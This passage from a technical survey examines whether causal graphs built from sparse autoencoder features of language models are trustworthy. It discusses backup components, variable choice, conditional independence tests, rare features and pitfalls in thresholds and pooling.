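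Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads removed, and ranking candidates by how much the ablation effect grows when the primary heads are gone. If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model.

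Real backups may be easier to detect than this. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small also copy names on more general text, so testing a wider range of prompts could reveal connections that don't show up with a single template.

Mueller distinguishes backups from overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would be enough. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would have shattered even if one of them had missed, so a simple counterfactual test implies that neither rock broke it. With a backup, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

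*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal overdetermined network. Two variables, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is on if at least one of them is. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, and a circuit containing only A or only B has perfect explanatory faithfulness. Observational data doesn't reveal the connections either, because A and B are exact copies and the method for a known order would delete both arrows to the output.

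Forcing A on when X is off reveals A's influence, because the output then turns on. Mueller therefore recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that neither is enough alone. Corrupting parts of a normal run can't recover every input when any one of them is enough to produce the output. Restoring parts of a corrupted run has the same limitation when all the inputs are necessary.

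It isn't clear how common strict overdetermination is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so ablating one still makes a measurable difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes theoretical work suggesting that redundancy should be common, because gradient descent on hierarchically structured data favours symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components. However, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit for distinguishing animate from inanimate things in four models, searching again, and finding no compact replacement. That search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

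Testing directly for redundancy requires ablating components together, and there are far too many pairs of features to test them all. Recorded data could supply a shortlist, because components that do the same job at the same time will usually be strongly statistically dependent. The shortlist would omit any backup component that is inactive on every prompt in the corpus.

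## Are learned features suitable variables for a causal graph?

The examples so far took the features as given, but the arrows that the tests find between them also depend on how a researcher divides the system into variables. The philosopher James Woodward (2015) points out in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that, with many methods of causal inference, researchers reach different conclusions about the same system when they describe it with different variables. He argues that some choices of variables are better than others.

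SAE training favours dictionaries that reconstruct activations accurately from a few active features, but it does not select for good causal variables. A dictionary could reconstruct activations well even if the model used none of its features as separate quantities. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (2025) defends choosing variables according to the available measurements and modelling techniques. That is a fair reason to start with SAE features, but it doesn't show that they can be interpreted causally.

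### Distinct variables with definite effects

A cause has to be distinct from its effect. Saying hello loudly doesn't cause saying hello, because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. Philosophers have usually explained distinctness as the absence of overlap or logical implication. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* instead proposes a test called independent fixability. Variables pass if separate interventions could set them to every combination of the values they can have individually. "Could" means that logic, mathematics and the meanings of the variables allow it, even if no ordinary cause would bring it about.

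The two ways of saying hello fail this test. A particle's position and momentum pass it, even though the definition of momentum refers to changes in position. So a definition that links two variables disqualifies them only if it restricts which values they can have together.

Setting a variable should also have a definite effect. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, discusses the standard example of total cholesterol. Its main components are LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A patient can reach a medium total with medium amounts of both or with a lot of LDL and little HDL, so setting the total to medium has no single effect on heart disease. Woodward requires all, or almost all, ways of realising a value to have the same effect. Dong adds that whether a variable meets this requirement depends on the effect in question,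 so total cholesterol might still be a good variable for some other outcome.

An SAE feature is also a summary, since many activation vectors give it the same value. Setting the feature means changing the vector, but this alone doesn't rule the feature out as a cause. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that no summary could be a cause if interventions on it had to leave the underlying details unchanged. Whether the feature is a suitable causal variable depends on whether later features respond the same way whichever vector produces its value. A researcher could check this by raising the feature to the same value in two ways, for instance once by moving the activation along the feature's decoder direction and once along its encoder row, and comparing the results.

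### Features that share a vector

Features in different layers easily pass the fixability test. Even if a layer-10 feature normally copies a layer-5 feature, patching can turn off the layer-10 feature while the layer-5 feature stays on. The two are therefore distinct variables, even though independence tests fail when one is an exact copy of the other.

Features in the same layer are harder to treat as separate variables because the encoder computes them all from one vector. Suppose the vector has two coordinates and the encoder has three rows of equal length, pointing 120 degrees apart. The rows add up to zero, so their dot products with the vector do too. If the encoder has no biases and keeps only positive results, no intervention on the vector can make all three features active at once. Real dictionaries have far more features than the vector has coordinates. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has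 65,536 features, while the model's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, so at most 2,304 of the dot products can vary freely before the threshold is applied.

Researchers usually set a feature by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation, which can change the encoder's reading of other features. If two features have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, then raising one feature by 1 raises the reading of the other by 0.5. A causal graph treats the encoder reading in the recorded data and the amount added through the decoder as one variable, which is accurate only if the features' directions barely overlap.

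### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary divides one concept among several features. For example, it might have one feature for plural subjects that are people and another for plural subjects that are things. If each is active in a quarter of prompts, they would be active together in about 6% of prompts if they were independent. But they are never active together, because no subject is both a person and a thing. They are dependent because of what they mean, not because either suppresses the other.

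In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose half the prompts have a plural subject, and in a tenth of those the subject is "secretaries". A dictionary with a feature for plural subjects and another for "secretaries" could activate both on that word. But sparsity training favours fewer active features, so the "secretaries" feature's decoder direction may come to include the plural direction, while the general feature stays off on that word. The general feature is then active in 45% of prompts and never together with the "secretaries" feature. The concepts are positively associated, since every "secretaries" subject is plural, but the features that supposedly track them are negatively associated.

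Like the two ways of saying hello, the concepts fail independent fixability, because a subject can't be "secretaries" without being plural. The features can produce a misleading graph even if every arrow in it is correct. A later feature for plural verbs would have arrows from both the general plural feature and the "secretaries" feature. Setting the "secretaries" feature would affect the verb, but only because that feature's direction includes plurality. Someone reading the labels might conclude that the model has a special rule for secretaries.

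When a concept is split across several features, layer order rules out arrows between those in the same layer. It still allows an arrow from a layer-8 feature for plural people to a layer-12 feature for plural things, and these two features will also be dependent. To remove that dependence, the conditioning set must include the rest of layer 8's information about plurality, which may be spread over many features.

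In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how many SAE features a concept is split across. They used a grammar to generate sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Most features tracked only one concept, but classifiers that predicted a concept from a limited number of features kept getting more accurate until they had at least 10 features. A graph with one node per concept would therefore discard much of the available information about each concept.

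### Encoders that fix the number of active features

Top-K SAEs keep the K largest encoder outputs and set the rest to zero. This makes features statistically dependent even if nothing in the model links them. Suppose exactly one of three features is active on each prompt, each equally often. Each feature is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Two features are never active together, so their covariance is 0 − 1/3 × 1/3 = −1/9. Their correlation is therefore −1/9 divided by 2/9, or −0.5.

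With n symmetric features, the correlation between any two is −1/(n − 1), regardless of K. For 65,536 features it is about −0.000015, which is too small to detect in any realistic sample. But causal discovery conditions on other features, which makes the dependence much stronger. Suppose K is 20 and we test two features while conditioning on all the others, 19 of which are active. Exactly one of the two must then be active, so if either could be, the state of one determines the state of the other. A dependence graph that conditions on the whole dictionary would connect such pairs regardless of what the model computes.

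This also weakens the check for hidden causes that uses dependence between features in the same layer. With a Top-K SAE, two features can remain dependent given all the recorded earlier features because only K features can be active at once. This limit also adds error to the data, since a zero may mean either that a concept is absent or that K other features were stronger. Encoders with a separate threshold for each feature, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, avoid this problem.

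### A slightly wrong variable in the middle of a chain

Suppose the correct graph is A → B → C, with linear relations and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. A and C then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their partial correlation given B is zero. Now suppose the SAE supplies only a proxy for B, which has a correlation of 0.9 with B and an error unrelated to A or C. The proxy's correlation with each of A and C is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The partial correlation of A and C given the proxy is

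(0.64 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72 × 0.72) ≈ 0.25.

A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly detect this, and a researcher would wrongly add a direct arrow from A to C. Neither more prompts nor the layer order would remove that arrow. Even a proxy correlated at 0.99 with B leaves a partial correlation of about 0.034, which a test with 10,000 prompts would usually detect.

The Causal Markov condition still holds for the full graph, in which the proxy is an effect of B. Putting the proxy in B's place is a mistake because conditioning on an effect of B doesn't block the path through B.

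Thresholding a graded feature has the same result. If B has a normal distribution and we record only whether it is above its average, A and C have a correlation of about 0.39 within each half of the data. Among the prompts where B is "on", its value ranges from barely above average to far above it. A is correlated with that value, so A still helps predict C.

An SAE can threshold a graded quantity even if the researcher does not. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one of nested brackets. One SAE feature was active only when the depth, or number of brackets still open, exceeded a threshold. In one case the average depth was 8.3 and the threshold was 11, so the feature could not distinguish a depth of 2 from a depth of 10. If the model uses the exact depth, conditioning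 on this feature will leave false connections between earlier and later features.

Combining several features into one variable can also hide a causal influence. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* gives the example of reducing two vectors to their first principal components, the directions in which each varies most. If the influence runs between the second components, the reduced data won't show it. The paper suggests comparing the independences among the combined variables with those among the full vectors, and adjusting the combination until they agree well enough. This comparison could work for small groups of features, but the full hidden state of a transformer layer would be a poor reference because it can determine the entire prompt.

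### The part the SAE leaves out

Later layers receive the SAE's error term along with its features. If a graph includes only the features, the error is an omitted variable that can carry influence from earlier features to later ones or act as a hidden common cause of several later features. The error term changes from prompt to prompt, so omitting it can do harm. Lorenzo Casini and colleagues (2021) note that omitting a common cause is harmless if it is constant across the population.

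The proxy with a correlation of 0.99 misses only 2% of B's variance, so a reconstruction error of a few per cent may not be negligible. The comparison is rough, because the share of variance missing from an activation need not match the share missing from any one concept. Still, it shows that good reconstruction is not enough to make the tests valid.

Adding the error to the graph brings back the difficulty with hidden states, because conditioning on the error and all the features fixes the whole activation. The error is easier to handle with interventions. Mueller and colleagues compute it before they change a feature and add it back afterwards, so it stays the same. Recorded data offer no equivalent, since no two prompts are likely to differ in one feature and have exactly the same error.

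### Evidence from moving the features

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether they could change concepts one at a time in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they found the feature with the greatest estimated effect and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. They then used classifiers on the last layer to measure how much the intended concept and the others changed.

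Selectivity here is the size of a feature's intended effect divided by the total size of its effects on other concepts. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 for SAEs trained on sentences whose concepts were only weakly correlated. A feature that scores 0.3 has side effects that add up to more than three times its intended effect. A second score, for how far each concept responds only to its own feature, averaged between 0.21 and 0.31. The best features scored much higher, with some selectivity scores above 1. Training on strongly correlated concepts made little difference overall, so correlated training data can't be the main explanation for the low scores.

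However, when the researchers moved two features together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. The two features could therefore be set together without interfering with each other's effects, even though each affected several concepts.

A feature with low selectivity can still be a causal variable, because a cause can have many effects, but its label becomes less reliable. If a "positive sentiment" feature also changes tense and domain, an arrow from it doesn't necessarily represent the influence of sentiment. The size of the intervention also matters. Five times the maximum is far outside the range the model normally encounters, and smaller changes might have fewer side effects.

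Some of the interference probably comes from overlapping directions. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on the overlap between decoder directions, then fine-tuned the model around each SAE. They took 30 maths problems about men and swapped the feature for one man's name with the feature for another's, using 12 names. Without the penalty, the new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time. With the strongest penalty, it appeared 74.9% of the time, and the model solved about as many problems as before.

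Name swaps improved clearly, but broader measures improved only slightly. The share of the original answer preserved after a swap rose from 0.763 to 0.773, but it fell under the two weaker penalties. The method also fine-tunes the model to make its features more separable, so a graph of the fine-tuned model may not describe the original.

Other features track a concept well but have no effect when researchers change their values. In a language of arithmetic expressions, Menon and colleagues found a feature that was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. When they set it to its maximum, to zero and to minus its maximum, the model still produced the correct number of expressions in all the examples they give, including one that needed eight. Changing a feature for adjectives also had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech in generated sentences.

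These results show that a feature can measure a quantity very accurately without being a way to control it. They don't show that the model ignores the count or the part of speech, since it may read the same information from other features that the intervention left alone. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar division in language models between features that detect a concept in the input and features that control it in the output. They therefore chose which features to move by estimated effect rather than by correlation.

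### Different dictionaries for the same model

Miller and colleagues review evidence that SAE features are not unique. SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn substantially different features. Researchers have also trained a second SAE on the features of the first and reconstructed them from a smaller set of features, which suggests that the original features were not basic units.

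How an SAE is trained also affects how well its reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour. Menon and colleagues replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how often the model still produced grammatical sentences in a simple fragment of English. For Top-K SAEs, the average was 92% without normalisation, but 0.4% when they normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions. No single setting worked best across all three of their languages and both ways of enforcing sparsity.

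If two seeds give different features, they will usually give different graphs. Both graphs could be correct, because an influence that is direct relative to one dictionary may pass through a feature that only the other dictionary has. So finding an arrow with one seed doesn't establish a fact about the model that holds regardless of the dictionary.

How serious this is depends on why the dictionaries differ. If each seed finds a different sample of the quantities the model uses, each graph is incomplete but its features are sound. If each seed mixes the same quantities in a different way, the features may have no special role in the computation. A researcher could get some evidence by training several SAEs and checking which features have close matches in all of them, though agreement could also reflect a bias the SAEs share.

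### Learning variables with a guarantee

In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover both the variables and the relations between them. The central question is identifiability, meaning whether the data and assumptions determine the variables uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as order or scale.

Observational data alone do not determine which variables belong in a causal graph. Menon and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Francesco Locatello and others, according to which infinitely many models with differently mixed variables can produce the same dataset. For example, if A and B are independent normal variables with a variance of 1, then so are (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, and the distribution gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

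A second dataset can settle the choice. Suppose the variance of A rises to 4 in another corpus while the variance of B stays the same. A and B remain independent, but the mixed variables now have a correlation of 0.6. If we assume the true variables are independent in both corpora, only A and B fit. Other methods use interventions that affect few variables, pairs of examples that differ in only some respects, or changes over time. Researchers can produce such data for a language model by editing prompts, but it is hard to know whether an edit changed only a few of the underlying variables.

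Mueller and colleagues included one method of this kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between paired examples. It recovered the known concepts better than the other unsupervised methods, and its performance held up until two concepts were perfectly correlated. But it didn't reliably make the concepts easier to change separately. At a correlation of 0.9 between training concepts, its average selectivity in Pythia-70M was 0.62, about twice that of a standard SAE, but in Gemma 2 2B both scored 0.25. Classifiers trained on labelled examples identified the concepts better than any SAE, so a researcher who already knows which concepts belong in the graph has little reason to look for them in an SAE's dictionary.

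Another approach is to look for a causal abstraction, a small causal model whose variables summarise a larger one. An abstraction is valid if intervening on the large model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the small model. Researchers usually propose the small model themselves. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn it from the activations.

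They assume that all influence between low-level variables, such as neurons, passes through a small number of hidden factors. Neurons feed factors, and factors feed later neurons. If the system has this structure, the model over the factors is a valid abstraction. To identify the factors, they need an "anchor" assumption that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one fed only by that factor. The connections of these neurons reveal the factor's connections. Each factor must also have at least two neurons feeding it, and the neurons must satisfy causal sufficiency, the Causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness. Even then, a factor's values are known only up to an arbitrary relabelling, unless some of the relations are linear. The theory also assumes that the number of factors is known.

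In simulations that met the assumptions and had some linear relations, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in each. On a measure of dependence that allows for nonlinear relations, the factors scored 0.72 against divisibility by 2, 3 and 6, and 0.07 against unrelated properties such as divisibility by another prime. One factor tracked divisibility by 2 closely, but the match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker. The networks might have used another method for that part.

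This result is promising for such small networks, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them because their neurons are deterministic and causal faithfulness fails. Applying the method to a transformer would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. The anchor assumption would also be hard to verify in a transformer, since every layer writes to a residual stream that all later layers can read.

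## How reliable are independence tests on activation data?

Even with well-chosen features, researchers have to infer independence from a finite number of prompts, and they can make two kinds of error. They can find a dependence that doesn't exist (a false alarm), which leaves an extra edge in the graph. They can also miss a real dependence and delete its edge, which can cause errors in the directions of other edges, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) note in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*.

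### Partial correlation

The usual test in PC is partial correlation. We predict X and Y from the conditioning features Z by linear regression, and then correlate the two sets of prediction errors. If that correlation is r, Fisher's transformation of it is

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

With n independent samples and k conditioning features, the test rejects independence at the 5% level when √(n − k − 3) × |z| exceeds 1.96. For r = 0.05 and ten conditioning features, this statistic is about 1.6 with 1,000 prompts and 5.0 with 10,000. Each conditioning feature reduces the effective sample size by one, as Kalisch and Bühlmann note, so the test can't condition on a whole dictionary unless there are more prompts than features.

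If the features are jointly normal, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) assumes joint normality when it uses PC. Without normality, a partial-correlation test can fail badly. Suppose X and Y each equal Z² plus noise, where Z and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but their partial correlation given Z is 2/3, because Z² is uncorrelated with Z and so linear regression on Z leaves it in both residuals.

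### Tests that allow for curves

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, replace the straight lines with any regression method that predicts well. For each sample they multiply the two prediction errors to get R = (X − predicted X) × (Y − predicted Y). The test statistic is

T = √n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R).

Under conditional independence, T is approximately standard normal if the regressions are accurate enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n.

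The denominator of T matters when a third quantity scales both features. Suppose X = Z × N₁ and Y = Z × N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but a partial-correlation test at the 5% level would reject independence about 26% of the time. T avoids this because its denominator uses the spread of the products of the residuals.

However, T misses dependences that average out, as in the film-review example, where "not" reverses the relation between the adjective and the verdict.

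Kernel tests can detect such cases. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced the best-known one, KCI. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, explain it through a condition that holds exactly when X and Y are independent given Z:

E[w(Z) × (f(X) − E[f(X) | Z]) × (g(Y) − E[g(Y) | Z])] = 0

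for all functions f, g and w with finite variance. For the film reviews, a w that is 1 without "not" and −1 with it makes the left side nonzero. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two values, and it lets the test cover a very large family of smooth functions at once. The calculation needs a similarity for every pair of samples, which means 100 million of them for 10,000 prompts.

Conditional mutual information measures how much Y tells us about X once we know Z. It is the average, over the data, of

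log [P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) × P(y | z))],

and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. For on/off features, we can estimate it by counting. But 20 conditioning features have more than a million on/off combinations, and the counts have to be reasonably large within each one that matters. For continuous features, a common method estimates the probabilities from distances between neighbouring samples, and finds the threshold by shuffling X among samples with similar values of Z.

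### Regressing each feature on all the others

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, avoid testing pairs separately. They predict each feature from all the others by choosing the coefficients θ that minimise

mean squared error + λ × Σ|θ|.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The feature's neighbours are the other features whose coefficients are nonzero. Both SAE studies that estimated dependence graphs, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* and *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used this method.

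For normally distributed data, the method estimates the dependence graph, whose edges correspond to the nonzero entries of the inverse covariance matrix. *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (Loh and Bühlmann, 2013) shows that for linear models, even with non-normal noise, this matrix gives the "moralized" graph. The moralized graph is the causal graph without its arrowheads, plus an edge between any two parents of the same child.

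For example, the extra edge appears when C = A + B + noise, where A, B and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of A from B and C is (C − B)/2. B has a coefficient of −½ even though it is independent of A, because subtracting B removes its contribution to C.

This can happen within a single layer too. Suppose one hidden cause affects features 1 and 2, and a separate hidden cause affects features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are independent, but conditioning on feature 2 makes them dependent, so the graph joins them.

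Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that the penalty λ that predicts best on new data selects too many neighbours. In their example, one pair of variables is related and the rest are unrelated, and the probability of getting the neighbourhood wrong approaches 1 as the number of unrelated variables grows. Their guarantee for larger penalties assumes that no feature is nearly determined by the others, and duplicated SAE features violate this assumption.

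### Why every test needs an assumption

Shah and Peters proved that no conditional-independence test for continuous variables can both keep its false-alarm rate low on all data and still be useful for detecting real dependences. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most 5%, whatever the sample size. A test that ignored the data and reported a dependence at random 5% of the time would do as well.

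The proof starts with any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. It then modifies that distribution by rounding X to a finite number of digits and writing those digits far down the decimal expansion of Z, say after the thirtieth place. The new Z is almost identical to the old one, but it determines the rounded X, so X and Y are now independent given Z. Samples from the two distributions look the same, so a test that detects the dependence in the first must also wrongly report dependence in the second.

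He et al. doubt that such a contrived distribution explains why tests fail in practice. But it seems less contrived inside a transformer, because the result of Nikolaou et al. implies that a complete hidden state determines the whole prompt, and some of that information may lie in numerical differences too small for any practical regression to use.

The theorem requires Z to be continuous. If Z has only two values, we can split the data by value and run an ordinary independence test in each part. The theorem also doesn't apply if we already know the distribution of X given Z. Otherwise, we have to rule out some distributions in advance to get a useful test.

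| Test | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Partial correlation | The features are jointly normal |
| Shah and Peters's T | The regressions predict X and Y from Z accurately enough |
| KCI | Kernel regression can learn how X and Y vary with Z |
| Conditional mutual information | Each combination of values of Z has enough samples, or the distributions change smoothly with Z |
| L1 regression | The features are jointly normal, and each has few neighbours and some variation of its own |

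He et al. trace KCI's frequent false positives to errors in its regressions. If both regressions miss the same nonlinear effect of the conditioning variable Z, their residuals share that effect and look dependent. Kernels for Z that make the test more sensitive to real dependence also tend to produce more of these false positives.

### Rare features

SAE features are inactive on most tokens. Suppose two features are each active on 0.1% of tokens. If they are independent, we expect them to be active together once in a million tokens. Four or more joint activations would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so four would be reasonable evidence of positive dependence. But independent features would also have no joint activations 37% of the time, so a million tokens aren't enough to establish negative dependence.

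Conditioning on a third unrelated feature with the same frequency leaves almost no joint activations to test. Among the 1,000 tokens where it is active, we expect one activation of each of the other two and 0.001 joint activations. We would need a billion tokens to expect one where all three are active.

Independence tests have more data when features are closely related. Suppose a third feature is active on 1,000 tokens and causes two others, each active on half of those tokens. The two will then be active together on about 250 tokens, which is plenty for a test. But building a causal graph also requires testing unrelated pairs, and a missing edge between two rare features may only reflect a lack of data.

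Fisher's formula is also unreliable at these frequencies because it relies on a normal approximation. If two features are each active on 0.1% of a million tokens, six joint activations give a correlation of 0.005 and a test statistic of 5. Under the normal approximation, the probability of a result this extreme for independent features is about 6 in 10 million, but the true probability is about 6 in 10,000. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, all independent, about 80,000 of the 134 million pairs would reach six joint activations by chance, while the approximation predicts fewer than 80.

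Shuffling each feature's values separately gives a better baseline, because it breaks the relations between features but keeps their frequencies. The LessWrong post compares its edges with data shuffled this way.

### What a zero means

A zero from an SAE can mean that a concept is absent or that it is present below the threshold. In single-cell RNA sequencing, a zero can similarly mean that a gene is off or that the procedure missed its RNA.

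*Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts* (Dai, Ng and colleagues, 2024) shows that such zeros make the inferred graph too dense. Samples where a gene reads zero have different true expression levels, so conditioning on the reading leaves the gene's neighbours dependent, as happens with a thresholded feature in the middle of a chain.

One remedy for inaccurate zeros is to delete, for each test, the samples in which any conditioning variable is zero. The nonzero readings are accurate, so conditioning on them works as it should. This requires that whether a variable is zeroed depends only on its own true value. SAEs with a separate threshold for each feature meet this requirement, but Top-K SAEs don't, because they can set a feature to zero when other features are stronger.

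On simulated data in which about half the readings were lost, deletion gave more accurate edges than using all the samples for 64 of 90 combinations of dataset and algorithm. Reducing every gene to on or off, a shortcut also tempting for SAE features, did worse than using all the samples unchanged for 58 of the 90.

Deleting the zeros discards much more data for SAE features. If the conditioning feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, deletion discards 99.9% of the data, and with two such features that are unrelated, only about one token in a million remains. Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't apply to the discarded tokens, since Z has a single value there and an ordinary independence test is enough. Keeping the zeros is sound if later layers respond only to whether the feature is on, but if they respond to a graded quantity that the SAE truncates to zero, a test on the zeros can falsely detect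 dependence.

Another option is to model the zeros explicitly. Yu, Drton and Shojaie (2020), in *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data*, use a "hurdle" model of gene expression. It gives the probability that a gene is on and, when it is on, its level with normal noise. Both depend on the values of the gene's parents and on whether those parents are on. Under a mild condition on how each parent enters the model, the distribution determines the whole causal graph, including edge directions that independences alone would leave undetermined. This suits SAE features in some ways, because one feature may affect whether another is active without affecting its strength. But the model assumes causal sufficiency, and a normal distribution fits poorly when every active value lies above a threshold.

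Other tests are designed for continuous variables that were recorded as only a few discrete levels. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) estimates the covariances of the underlying continuous variables and tests those. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) improves on earlier methods that lost information by reducing the data to two levels. Such a test could help when a feature has several informative levels, but it can't recover much from a feature that is zero on 999 out of 1,000 tokens.

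### Tokens from the same document

The standard guarantees for all these tests assume independent samples. Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a language, so a feature that is active on one token is likely to be active on nearby tokens too.

Suppose each document has 1,000 tokens, and two features are unrelated, but each feature's values at any two positions in a document have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the sample correlation between the features is then 1 + 999 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 11 times what the standard formula for independent tokens gives. A million tokens therefore provide as much evidence as about 91,000 independent ones. A test at the 5% level that uses the standard formula will wrongly reject independence about 55% of the time.

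Shuffling individual tokens won't reveal false positives caused by dependence between tokens in the same document, because shuffling removes that dependence. A better baseline keeps each document's sequence of values intact and pairs the first feature's values from one document with the second feature's values from a different document. Sampling one token per document is simpler but requires far more text.

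Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, treat whole documents as samples. They want to estimate effects in the outside world, such as whether the type of media coverage a bill receives changes how many legislators vote for it. The bill's text may influence both the coverage and the vote, so they adjust for it. They train a Top-K SAE with 128 features on text embeddings and use an L1-penalised regression to choose features that predict the treatment, which here is the type of coverage. They then test whether the remaining features improve the prediction on held-out documents, and add more features until the test detects no improvement.

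In experiments on about 18,000 newsgroup posts with simulated treatments and outcomes, the number of selected features varied from 22 to 109 across ten runs of one setting. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many features encode the same topic, so different runs select different ones. Matching documents on the selected features still reduced the average bias from 0.157 to 0.027, for a true effect of 2. An unstable selection can therefore be adequate for adjustment, where any set of features that captures the topic will do. Instability is a bigger problem for a feature graph, which has to show which particular features are connected.

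### The threshold and the number of edges

Tests on common features, unlike those on rare ones, can detect very weak dependence. With 10 million independent samples, a correlation of 0.0006 is significant at the 5% level. The shared prompt makes almost any two features dependent, so with a large enough sample, the inferred graph will connect nearly all the common ones.

At a fixed significance level, frequent features get edges more easily than rare ones. In a million independent tokens, two features that are each active 10% of the time get an edge if they occur together about 2% more often than chance. Two features that are each active 0.1% of the time need to occur together about four times as often as chance, so a hub in the graph may just be a feature that is active often.

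The number of edges then depends mainly on where the researcher sets the threshold. In the LessWrong post, requiring an edge to appear in 30 resamples rather than 2 reduced the graph from 57,047 edges to 302. It is more informative to report how strong each dependence is, with its uncertainty, and to keep only the edges above a stated strength.

Testing many pairs also adds false alarms. At the 5% level, 134 million independent pairs would produce about 6.7 million. Researchers usually control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported edges that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m. Reporting the first k edges keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the p-values are accurate and the tests are independent or have a suitable form of positive dependence.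 The procedure doesn't correct p-values that are wrong because of rare activations or shared documents.

Knockoffs are another way to control false discoveries. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same relations to the other features but no further connection with the outcome. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy. The method avoids Shah and Peters's theorem by assuming we know the joint distribution of the features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to SAE features, but first keeps only those with the highest average activation, because it can't estimate the covariances of tens of thousands of features from fewer samples. This step tends to remove rare features before testing.

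In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compared knockoffs with a procedure that ablates each feature and controls false discoveries under any dependence between the tests. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, the ablation procedure found six relevant features among 89 candidates, while knockoffs based on a normal distribution found none. The methods differ in more than their statistics, since ablation also provides interventional evidence, but a normal distribution poorly describes data that are mostly zeros.

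### Pooling two corpora

Because test results are relative to the prompt distribution, combining corpora can change them.

Suppose two features are each active on 20% of tokens in a corpus of code and on 2% in a corpus of legal text, and are independent within each corpus. If we pool equal amounts of both, each feature is active on 11% of tokens. The two are active together on 2.02%, compared with 1.21% if they were independent. Pooling creates a positive dependence that neither corpus contains. If instead one feature is active on 20% of code tokens and 2% of legal tokens, and the other has the reverse rates, they are active together on 0.4% of the pooled tokens, and the dependence is negative.

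Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found this problem in real SAE data. They measured how strongly features predict the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer on several tasks. When they pooled the prompts for a task, most of the regression coefficient typically came from differences between groups of prompts with different answers and lengths. They therefore analysed each combination of task, answer and prompt length separately.

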